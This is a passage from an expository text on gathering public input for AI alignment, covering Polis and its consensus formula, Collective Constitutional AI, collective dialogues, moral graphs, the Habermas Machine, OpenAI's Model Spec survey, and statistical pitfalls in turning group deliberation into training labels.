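Polis, the best-known tool of this kind, is open-source software that dates from 2012. vTaiwan used it to consult people about regulating Uber, and in 2018 a German political movement called Aufstehen drew more than 33,000 people into one conversation. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021), a conversation works like this:

1. The organisers pose a question and write some "seed" statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on.
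2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses agree, disagree or pass.
3. Anyone can add a short statement, but nobody can reply to someone else's.
4. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Agree counts as 1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. If someone hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills the gap with that statement's average.
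5. Principal component analysis places the participants on a two-dimensional map, as in Winterthur. People who vote alike end up close together.
6. A clustering algorithm divides the points into between two and five opinion groups.

The software then lists the statements that most distinguish the groups and those that all of them tend to support.

The ban on replies prevents quarrels, but it also stops people from asking what a statement means. Someone who spots a mistake can only write another statement, which supporters of the first may never see. People who write nothing can still vote, so their views count, unlike in the health-policy trial's forum.

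### The formula for group-aware consensus

To find statements with support from every side, Polis calculates a group-aware consensus score. It first estimates the share of each group that agrees:

Group's agreement rate = (agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)

The score is the product of these rates across all groups. The added 1 and 2 set the rate at one half when nobody has voted, and stop a couple of early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. A pass ("unsure") counts in the denominator, so it lowers the score as much as a vote against.

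Suppose a conversation has one group of 800 people and another of 200, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Support in group of 800 | Support in group of 200 | Total support | Product of group rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement A wins an ordinary vote by 800 to 700 because the larger group outweighs the smaller one. Statement B wins on group-aware consensus, with an exact score of 0.488 to A's 0.193. The added 1 and 2 hardly affect these scores because the groups are so large.

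The score is a product of rates that can't exceed 1, so it can't be higher than the rate in the least supportive group. A score of 0.72 therefore means that estimated support is at least 72% in every group. A low score is harder to interpret because the score also depends on the number of groups. If 70% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.49 with two groups, 0.34 with three and 0.17 with five. Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups therefore aren't directly comparable. Organisers could adjust for this by taking the square root for two groups, the cube root for three and so on, which gives 0.7 in each of these cases.

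The score also depends on how the software divides participants into groups. Suppose it splits the group of 200 into one group of 150, where 80% support statement B, and another of 50, where 40% do. B's score falls from 0.49 to about 0.22, even though the votes are the same.

In *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), Gelauff recalculated the number of groups in 112 Polis conversations from the final votes. In 42 of them, his number differed from Polis's and was usually higher. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the last one, so its groups partly reflect the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff doesn't claim that his numbers are more accurate, but organisers can repeat the calculation with two, three, four and five groups and put more trust in statements that stay near the top each time.

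The score also doesn't protect every minority. Polis forms groups from votes, so disabled people, for example, won't form their own group unless they vote differently from others on many statements. If 50 of them object to a single principle but otherwise vote like everyone else, Polis will spread them across the larger groups, where their objection barely lowers the score.

### Who writes statements, and who sees them

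Gelauff also studied participation in 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Only 15.8% of participants wrote a statement. The median participant cast 28 votes in their first session, while the most active tenth cast 136 or more. A quarter cast six or fewer, and Polis normally leaves people with fewer than seven votes out of its map. Their votes count towards a statement's totals but don't help define the groups.

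In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify, about 55% of the statements participants submitted received no votes from other participants. Most of these statements were in a few very large conversations. In a typical conversation, nearly nine in ten statements received a vote from at least one other participant.

Polis chooses the next statement by a weighted lottery. The weight is:

Priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

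Here S is the number of votes so far, a and p are the shares of agree and pass votes (with the same added 1 and 2), and E is higher for statements that separate people on the map. The last factor helps new statements, starting at 9 and falling to 5 after five votes and 3 after ten.

A few early votes can therefore determine how many people see a statement. Polis automatically counts the author as agreeing. If the next three people also agree, the statement has about 39 times the priority it would have if all three had passed, and about six times the priority if all three had disagreed, for the same value of E. Someone who asks three friends to vote early gains an advantage similar to speaking first in a meeting.

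The formula also favours popular statements over unpopular ones. Gelauff calculates that after 30 votes, a statement with unanimous support has 961 times the priority of one that everybody rejects. Of the statements with at least ten outside votes, 81.7% drew more agreement than disagreement. The share is almost as high, at 80.2%, when statements with only one outside vote are included, so the formula probably doesn't cause most of the agreement.

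Before January 2018, Polis gave every statement the same priority, and a software fault made it do so again between March 2025 and July 2026. Anyone who ran a conversation during those 16 months used a different procedure from the documented one, probably without knowing it.

Order matters less if people vote on everything. In 48 conversations where this was common, the median participant answered 93% of the available statements, compared with 15% in 64 more open-ended ones. Participants in the 48 conversations also typically cast more votes in their first session (33 compared with 27) in the same time, just under four minutes. People may make more effort when they can see the end, although Gelauff warns that his data can't establish the cause. Organisers could collect statements in one round, cut them to about 35, and ask everyone to vote on all of them in a second, though someone would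 have to choose which statements to keep.

### Seeds, duplicates and moderation

Organisers already make many such choices. They wrote a median of 23 seed statements per conversation, and 29.4% of the votes on seeds were disagreements, against 17.0% of those on participants' statements. Divisive statements shape the map more, so organisers may influence the opinion groups more than their share of the statements suggests. Organisers may simply have tried to cover both sides of an argument, while participants wrote what they hoped others would support. Gelauff can't tell which explanation is right.

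In 61% of the conversations, the organisers added more statements after voting had begun. Of these added statements, 9.8% closely resembled something a participant had already written, while only 0.2% resembled something a participant wrote later. Polis doesn't let organisers edit a statement, so some of those resembling earlier statements were probably corrected copies.

Near-duplicate statements can give an idea extra weight without splitting its support, since people can agree with all of them. Five versions of the same idea fill five columns in the table, which pushes its supporters and opponents further apart on the map. If all five end up in a constitution, and the training process draws principles at random, the idea comes up five times as often. A vocal participant could exploit this by submitting one demand in several wordings. Organisers should merge duplicates before they calculate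 the groups, and count each person's vote on the idea once.

Moderators have the most direct control. In about half of the conversations with a known policy, a moderator had to approve each new statement before anyone could see it. Across the 112 classified conversations, moderators rejected about 45% of participants' statements, and Polis doesn't notify authors of the decision.

One piece of evidence suggests that moderators weren't mainly suppressing unpopular opinions. Statements that had received at least ten votes before a moderator removed them drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement than similar statements that stayed, mostly because more people passed, not because more disagreed. People often pass on statements that are vague or off the subject. This evidence doesn't cover statements that moderators rejected before anyone had voted. Organisers could publish every rejected statement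 with a reason, and have a second person check a sample without seeing the first decision.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used Polis to write a constitution for a language model. Anthropic had written its existing constitution itself and acknowledged that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing the model's values. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

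A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults. The researchers excluded people who hadn't read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They thought this would cause little bias, but the survey they cite found that only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023. The filter may have removed a large part of the population the sample was supposed to represent. The researchers also couldn't balance the sample by race, because the company's tools didn't allow it.

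#### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

The researchers started the conversation with 21 seed statements, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They changed Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced repetition and nonsense. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant, though the paper gives the average as 34.

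Only 275 statements remained after moderation. Using criteria set in advance, the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, and anything irrelevant or too badly worded to understand. Where possible, they reworded a statement instead of deleting it. They removed about three quarters of the submitted statements, compared with 45% in Gelauff's conversations.

Some of these decisions would be harder to defend today. The researchers rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model could not report anything. An AI agent with access to email can, so a developer repeating the exercise would need to let people vote on that statement.

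Polis found two opinion groups. Group-aware consensus scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers selected the 95 highest-scoring statements, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Both groups therefore supported every selected statement by a wide margin, but the cut-off did not reflect a decision about how much support a rule should need. A statement that 84% of each group supported would have scored 0.71 and been excluded.

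Three researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, such as changing "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the finished constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making replies accessible, including to disabled people. It also described what a chatbot should do more often than what it should avoid.

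#### How the trained models compared

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human data on helpfulness.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score from human raters | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
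| Harmlessness, Elo score from human raters | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the two models are equivalent on all four tests, but according to the text, the difference in harmlessness is just statistically significant, in favour of Anthropic's constitution. The difference is small. Elo scores work like the rewards in the Bradley-Terry model, so a gap of 22 points means that raters would choose the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time.

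The public model was less biased in all nine areas of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The areas include age, religion and race. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which fits the principle about accessibility.

However, the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the nine results aren't nine separate confirmations. Training each model several times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. Cautious models may also score better on the test, because the right answer to such questions is that nobody can tell. The public model declined to give political opinions more often.

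That reluctance also made the public model's answers to questions from American opinion surveys two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. People had asked for an impartial chatbot, not one that shared their opinions, so a developer who judged the model by how closely it matched public opinion would be penalising it for doing what the public wanted.

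The public model was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, and the people who compared the models hadn't written the principles. The obvious next step is to show the original participants pairs of replies, without saying which model wrote each one, and ask which they prefer.

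### What followed

The experiment affected at least one product. In its model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle encouraging respect for disability rights, which came from this research.

CIP later developed a version that any group could use with an open model. According to CIP's *Community Models*, members write and vote on principles in Polis, and the constitution includes only those with high support in every opinion group. For each question, the model drafts an answer, checks it against the constitution and revises it. A community can therefore change a principle without paying to retrain the model, although every answer takes longer to produce.

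The three groups that CIP describes are Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian influencers and the Second Life Project, which helps people return to society after long prison sentences. Under the project's constitution, the chatbot had to put advice from a lawyer ahead of contact with a parole officer, because standard advice can put former prisoners at risk. CIP thinks an outside panel of experts would probably have missed this.

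All three finished their constitutions, but many members then hardly used the chatbots. CIP attributes this to people being able to get what they want from a personal chatbot by changing their prompts, and concludes that a shared constitution makes more sense for a system that individuals can't control, such as a school district's AI tutor. This is plausible, but CIP hasn't tested it on such a system. Members may also have found ChatGPT more convenient.

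The credits in Anthropic's current constitution list no comparable role for the public. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, include several Claude models among the authors and thank Anthropic staff and external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) has since described discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Like other purposive samples, these groups can raise objections but can't show how many people share them.

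### Collective dialogues, moral graphs and the Habermas Machine

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public. Two of the teams developed the collective dialogues and moral graphs described below. Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine separately.

#### Collective dialogues

In a live collective dialogue, a moderator asks hundreds of people the same open question. Everyone types an answer at the same time and then votes on a sample of the others' answers. A statistical model estimates how they would have voted on the rest, so the moderator can see within minutes which answers have wide support and ask a follow-up question. In an asynchronous dialogue, people answer and vote whenever they like. This makes recruitment easier, but the organisers have to write most questions in advance or run another round.

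Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used the method to write guidelines for chatbots on medical advice, vaccines and wars. They looked for answers with support across demographic groups, had GPT-4 turn these into a draft policy, and revised it with help from experts and the public. The process took two weeks and cost about $10,000 for more than 1,500 participants. Between 75% and 81% of the public supported the final guidelines, with at least 70% support in every age, gender, religious, racial, educational and party group.

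A policy gets high support more easily when the organisers have assembled it from points of agreement. To learn whether the guidelines were better than a developer's own, the researchers could have asked people to choose between the two without naming the source of either.

#### Moral graph elicitation

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts with a difficult request, such as a girl asking a chatbot for advice about abortion. A language model interviews each participant alone about how the chatbot should respond and why. It then writes a "values card" that describes what the person thinks the chatbot should pay attention to.

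Next, participants read about someone who moves from one value to another and say whether that person has become wiser. If enough people say yes, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The arrows form a moral graph, and the values that participants judge wiser than many others rank highest.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive requests. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highly, although nobody had told participants who was an expert. This is encouraging because a majority vote could easily have overridden those values. The satisfaction figures are weaker evidence, since people in DeepMind's charity experiment also felt included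 when their influence hadn't increased.

#### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion, and works with groups of about five:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question.
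2. A language model drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the winner.
4. Members read and rate the leading statements, and privately write criticisms of the winner.
5. The language model drafts revised statements, and the members vote again.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not professionals, so they might have preferred a trained mediator's statements. Groups also became less divided after the process. The revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more weight than the size of the minority would suggest. This is evidence against the common worry that machine summaries drop minority views, at least when people can criticise the draft.

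A group statement can also be too vague to train on. If four members want a chatbot to name a political party and one doesn't, the statement may be that the chatbot should do so "with care". All five might accept this, but an annotator couldn't use it to choose between two replies.

#### What happens to unequal voice

None of these methods gives anyone more airtime for being louder, but each leaves other ways to gain influence.

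| Method | What protects quieter people | How unequal influence can return |
|---|---|---|
| Polis | Everyone can vote, and nobody can reply | Few people write, and early votes decide who sees a statement |
| Collective dialogue | Everyone answers the same question | A moderator chooses the follow-ups, and clear writers may attract more votes |
| Moral graph elicitation | Each person has a private interview | The interviewing model words every value |
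| Habermas Machine | People write privately, and the simulated election counts each person once | A long or well-argued opinion may shape the drafts more |

Written methods let organisers audit one person's influence by removing that person's contribution and running the process again, which they cannot do with a live meeting. With the Habermas Machine, they can delete one person's opinion, generate the group statement again and see how much it changes. They would have to repeat this several times, because the model's wording also varies by chance. If removing one member changes the statement far more than removing any other, that person had unusual influence on the first draft.

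### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

Continuing its work on public input, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and reported the results in *Collective alignment* (2025). About a third of participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries. All had to be able to read English.

Participants judged examples rather than the document itself. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four replies and explained their ranking. Three of the replies covered a range of views, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants also scored ready-made criteria for a good reply and wrote their own.

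To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to the document. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. Suppose agreement means preferring the same reply from a pair. If participants split 80 to 20 on every pair, no ranker could agree with them more than 80% of the time, so 80% would be the best possible result. If they were unanimous on every pair, a ranker with 80% agreement would be wrong a fifth of the time.

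The ranker may also have agreed with people because of its earlier training on human preferences, which OpenAI notes probably affected how it read the Model Spec. OpenAI could check this by having the ranker rank the replies without seeing the document. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be little evidence about the document.

#### From rankings to changes

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a language model analysed the disagreements, generated new wording and tested whether it made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, which a language model checked against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed, but no researcher could read explanations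 from a million people.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, including clarifications of the existing text, postponed others, and set aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered risks that the survey hadn't asked about, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI also notes that people judged replies about erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety.

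These concerns are reasonable, but OpenAI could have presented them to the participants and asked whether the concerns changed their minds. It also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It did publish the survey data, so other researchers can look for proposals it overlooked.

Some participants probably had more influence than others. A participant who reviewed 20 prompts supplied four times as many rankings as one who reviewed five, and a persuasive explanation may have had more effect on the proposals than a short one.

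### Are the principles too broad?

Critics complain that public constitutions contain little that anyone would dispute. CIP found that people tend to suggest abstract values, such as fairness, before concrete needs.

Selecting statements by consensus makes this worse. If 95% of both groups agree that a chatbot should be respectful, the statement scores 0.90 and goes into the constitution. If 60% of both groups want a chatbot to give its own opinion when asked, that statement scores 0.36 and is left out, even though the developer would have learned far more from it. Huang and colleagues accept that people may support the same principle but disagree about how to apply it. Their constitution also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict.

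The usual response is to ask people about specific cases. OpenAI did this, and CIP now recommends starting with prompts that existing models get wrong. But someone then has to work out the general rule behind people's answers, which OpenAI admits is "not an exact science". Developers could combine principles and cases by asking people to vote on a principle, showing them replies from a model that follows it, and letting them change the wording.

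In *Computing consensus* (2026), Connor argues that Polis doesn't produce consensus, because people reach consensus by talking, while Polis only finds a pattern in their votes on isolated statements. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a civic association in the Netherlands. His group gave up Polis after one trial because they saw no connection between the statements the software had identified as consensus.

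Connor is right that the word implies too much. In the earlier example, 70% of each group agreed with statement B, but the groups never discussed it and might support it for opposite reasons. The votes are still useful if organisers describe them as overlapping support, and some of its supporters already say Polis should supplement discussion, not replace it. Connor relies mainly on public interviews, papers and media coverage, so her article can't show how most participants see the results.

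### Who has the final say?

In all of these projects, the developer could ignore the result. Anthropic's researchers helped choose the cut-off for the public constitution, and OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, notes that Anthropic's 2026 constitution ranks the company's instructions first, then those of businesses that use Claude, then those of ordinary users. The blogger thezvi adds in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document doesn't say who has to approve amendments.

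Developers can reply that they are responsible for what their models do, and that they know about risks the public hasn't seen. A survey of 1,000 people shouldn't be able to force a company to release something dangerous. These concerns justify giving developers a veto in particular cases, but they don't justify making every decision in private.

Before anyone votes, a developer could promise either to adopt each statement that scores above a published cut-off or to explain within three months why it won't. It could also let an independent organisation moderate the statements. Outsiders could then count how many qualifying statements the developer adopted and judge its reasons for rejecting the rest.

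## Turning what people said into training data

A fair session can still produce misleading training data if the developer stores or summarises the results badly. For preference labels, the developer mainly has to decide how to record disagreement and how much weight to give people who influenced one another. For a constitution, someone has to turn hours of talk into a few sentences and decide which of those sentences had real support.

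### What each kind of label keeps

According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the usual training method assumes that combining people's answers recovers the true signal when they disagree. That makes sense for a drug dose. But if seven people out of ten prefer a chatbot that won't name a political party, there may be no single signal to recover. The developer can store their answers in four ways:

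| What the developer stores | Entry | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every private rating | Ten rows, each with a person, a group and a time | People's reasons, unless the form asked for them |
| A distribution | 0.7 for A | Who preferred which reply, and how many people answered |
| A majority label | A | The size of the majority, so 6 to 4 looks the same as 10 to 0 |
| One agreed answer | A or B | Private opinions, and whether the group voted, compromised or ran out of time |

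A developer can calculate the distribution and the majority from the private ratings, but can't recover each person's rating from either. The group's agreed answer needs its own column because it may differ from the majority and from every private rating.

If seven of ten raters prefer one response, training on their ten separate labels leads a reward model to the same gap between the two responses' scores, 0.85, as training on a single row with a target of 0.7. But the training loss is summed over labels, so the ten labels count ten times as much as the single row. If some items have three raters and others have 30, the developer has to choose whether every rating or every item should count equally.

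A majority label gives the model false certainty. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured this on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The researchers trained one model on the majority labels and another on the distribution of labels for each post. A third model learned to predict the labels of 106 annotators separately and then averaged the predictions.

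| | Majority labels | Distributions | Separate annotators, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where they disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers on posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive" | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods works well on the disputed posts. But accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the majority label, so a model that gave the minority's answer would be marked wrong. When three annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen one of them agrees with the majority only 67% of the time, so 58% is less bad than it looks. The confidence figures are more useful. Storing distributions made the model less confident in its wrong answers and barely reduced its accuracy.

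The annotators had also marked the words that led them to each label. In 73.1% of the pairs who disagreed over whether a post was "hate speech" or "offensive", the two people had marked largely the same words. They had probably read the post the same way but used different thresholds for hate speech. Muhumuza and colleagues therefore recommend a graded scale of harm. This is consistent with Ali and colleagues' finding that coarser ratings reduced toxicity less.

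Picking a winner also hides which other replies people found acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three replies and three raters, who could accept as many replies as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two replies had majority support, so picking a single winner would have discarded a reply that most raters accepted.

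Chua and colleagues link this to Malaysia's mix of cultures, but the count can't establish that. Participants accepted 65% of replies. If they had judged each reply at random, with a 65% chance of accepting it, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of cultural differences. Whatever the cause, a developer can avoid the loss by adding a "both are acceptable" option to the form.

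Recording a group's answer as agreed also requires a definition of agreement. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* applied several definitions to the same 100 human groups. The share of groups in full consensus was 24% under the dataset's own method, which carries earlier answers forward, 52% using the answers people submitted, and 57% counting only members who had posted a message. At least one person never posted in 55 of the groups, so the treatment of silent members matters a lot. A developer should write down its definition of agreement before the sessions start.

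### Why 120 people may count as 48

If 120 people rate a reply after discussing it in groups of six, their ratings aren't independent. The earlier formula for annotators with correlated errors applies within each group, and its denominator is called the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the group size and ρ is the within-group correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that lies between groups. With groups of six and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. Dividing 120 by 2.5 gives 48, so 120 people in these groups provide as much information as 48 independent people.

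| Within-group correlation | Design effect | Independent people that 120 are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 80 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 48 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 20 |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations fall between 0.00 and 0.20 in practice, so 0.3 is relatively high. But some discussion groups have to reach agreement, which students in a seminar usually don't.

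In the last row, everyone in a group gives the same answer. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that measuring more than one person per group then has no advantage. A developer who copies a group's agreed answer into each member's row creates this situation, with a file that has 120 rows but only 20 observations.

Suppose 70% of the 120 people prefer reply A. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 77%. With an effective sample of 48, the interval is about 56% to 81%. Both intervals use the Wilson method. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) found this method more accurate than the standard textbook formula. Anglin also recommends adjusting the degrees of freedom when observations come in clusters, which would make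 the second interval a little wider.

Dividing the same number of people into smaller groups preserves more information. At the same correlation, 40 groups of three give as much information as 75 independent people, while 12 groups of ten give as much as about 32. The correlation may change with group size, so organisers should estimate it from a pilot.

Fu, Samii and Wang (2026) explain in *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments* that random assignment keeps similar people from being systematically grouped together. But group members can still become alike by influencing each other once they start talking. If they don't influence each other, researchers can analyse randomly grouped people as individuals. Otherwise, researchers should use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for any similarity within groups.

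If the groups were random, private ratings from before the discussion can count as independent, but ratings from afterwards can't. Organisers can calculate the correlation between ratings within groups at both points. If it rises from 0.02 to 0.3, something in the sessions made members' ratings more alike.

### Keeping groups together in the test data

The same dependence can spoil the test of a reward model. Developers test the model on labels held back from training. If they hold back a random quarter of the participants, the chance that all five of someone's groupmates are also in the test set is about 0.25⁵, or one in a thousand, so almost everyone in the test set will have a groupmate in the training set. The model can then score well by learning how each group settled a question, and the score won't show how well it predicts people in other groups.

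*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) split its data by simulated rater, with 75% for training. Splitting by rater is a sensible minimum when people work alone, but after a discussion, all the data from a group has to stay on the same side of the split. With 20 groups, a developer could train on 15 and test on five. Five groups make a small test, so it is better to do this four times, holding out a different five each time, and average the results.

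This works only if the groups never mixed. In Winterthur, participants moved from groups of similar people to mixed groups, which linked almost everybody, so nobody could have split the second round's ratings cleanly. Organisers who want two rounds can divide the participants into four blocks, mix people only within each block, and then hold out one block at a time.

Holding out groups shows whether the model can predict new people's opinions of replies in its training data. Developers must also hold out prompts to find out how well it predicts opinions of new replies.

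### Coding what people said

People rarely state a finished principle in a discussion. They say that a reply was "a bit cold" or that the chatbot "should have told her to see someone". Researchers turn such remarks into data by coding them, which means giving each one a category, such as "wants more warmth". Two people usually code the same sample separately, compare their results and agree on a codebook that defines each category. One person can then code the rest. Bell, Schertel and colleagues (2026) used this method on language models' replies in *Beyond Preferences*. They later found three new themes, so they recoded the earlier replies.

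Agreement between coders is meaningful only if they worked alone. *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, reports that trainee coders matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time at first and 92.3% after seeing those labels. The paper warns against treating the second figure as independent reliability. If a project reports only the agreement coders reached after discussion, readers can't tell whether the coders judged alike or swayed each other, as participants can in a group.

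Coders should therefore keep their first labels alongside the agreed ones. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used both sets of labels to test whether debates between language models could reproduce the labels two experts had agreed on. The models reproduced about half of the agreed labels when they started from the experts' separate ones. Without those separate labels, they matched the agreed label on only 21.8% of 110 disputed remarks. Given these results, developers shouldn't let a model settle disputes between coders.

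Models may be more useful for routine coding. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the consensus of three runs of Google's Gemma model matched the consensus of three human coders on whether a message was relevant in 93.5% of 108 cases, while the three human coders all agreed with each other in 84.3%. The model isn't necessarily the better coder, because using consensus labels removes some of the noise, and three people have more chances to disagree than two sets of labels.

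### Counting people instead of remarks

Once coders have merged remarks that make the same point, they need to count how many people support it. The number of remarks is a poor guide, since listeners already tend to mistake one person's repetition for a common view. In this invented example, 120 people in 20 groups discuss how a chatbot should answer medical questions, and everyone later votes in private on the merged list:

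| Principle | Remarks | People who said it | Groups where it came up | Private votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be blunt about bad news | 41 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Give sources | 22 | 19 | 12 | 102 |
| Ask what other medicines the user takes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96 |

Counting remarks puts bluntness first, although three people made all 41 remarks about it. Counting people corrects this but puts the question about medicines last, because only one person thought of it. In the private vote, most of the others agree once they read it. Counting groups also helps show whether people had an idea independently, because three people in the same group may be repeating each other.

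STELA's method allowed a single participant to prompt a rule. The vote matters most for these rules, because other participants' silence in the discussion doesn't show whether they support or oppose them.

Merging remarks can also distort what people said. Software usually converts each remark into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups remarks whose numbers are close. "The chatbot should say which party it prefers" and "The chatbot should never say which party it prefers" may end up in the same group because they share a topic and most of their words, so someone has to read the groups. A subtler risk is merging remarks into a statement that is too vague. For example, "be considerate" can cover both a request for gentler wording and a request for shorter answers.

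### What language-model summaries leave out

With thousands of comments, a developer may want a language model to write the summary. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested how well this works. Their dataset, DeliberationBank, contains contributions from 7,500 Americans. Despite the name, participants wrote alone and didn't discuss anything. The researchers built it like this:

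1. They chose ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, and asked 300 people per question for a written opinion.
2. Five language models summarised sets of these opinions, which produced 750 summaries.
3. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, rated one summary and compared it with a second. They judged how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it.
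4. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict these judgements, and used it to score summaries from 18 language models.

The summaries represented unusual opinions less well. Software identified opinions that differed from others on the same side or theme. Across all ten questions, these scored an average of 0.036 lower than the rest for representation, on a scale from 0 to 1, while randomly chosen opinions scored only 0.001 lower. The gap for unusual opinions was similar for every summarising model, from 0.031 to 0.040.

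For two of the questions, the researchers collected opinions from 2,000 more people and asked whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. People who said yes scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on how AI had changed their lives. This group overlapped by less than 10% with the people the software had identified. People can misjudge how common their opinion is in either direction.

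Zhu and colleagues stress that the minority gap is 34 times the random one. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the ratio is so large partly because the random gap is only 0.001. Because they rescaled the ratings, the average minority gap of 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the original five-point scale, and a gap of 0.08 to about 0.6. The average gap is also half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models (0.072). The bias is modest but consistent, and switching to another model wouldn't remove it.

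The judge's accuracy is also in some doubt. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, which is better than the best general-purpose model (about 0.20) but still low enough to allow many errors. It may simply give lower scores to any opinion with unusual wording. The test may also overstate how well the judge agrees with people. Six people rated each summary, and the researchers describe splitting the ratings at random, so nearly every summary in the test data probably also appeared in the training data.

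Nobody compared the models with human summarisers, who may also neglect rare opinions, and a short summary of 1,000 comments has to leave something out. Letting people criticise a draft, as the Habermas Machine does, may reduce the problem.

Zhu and colleagues found that opinions near the start of the list had no consistent advantage in the two models they checked, which is reassuring about vocal participants. But each person wrote only one opinion, so the study can't show what happens when someone submits the same demand ten times. A developer could test this by copying one comment several times and summarising again.

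### Chain of Alignment: public goals and expert rules

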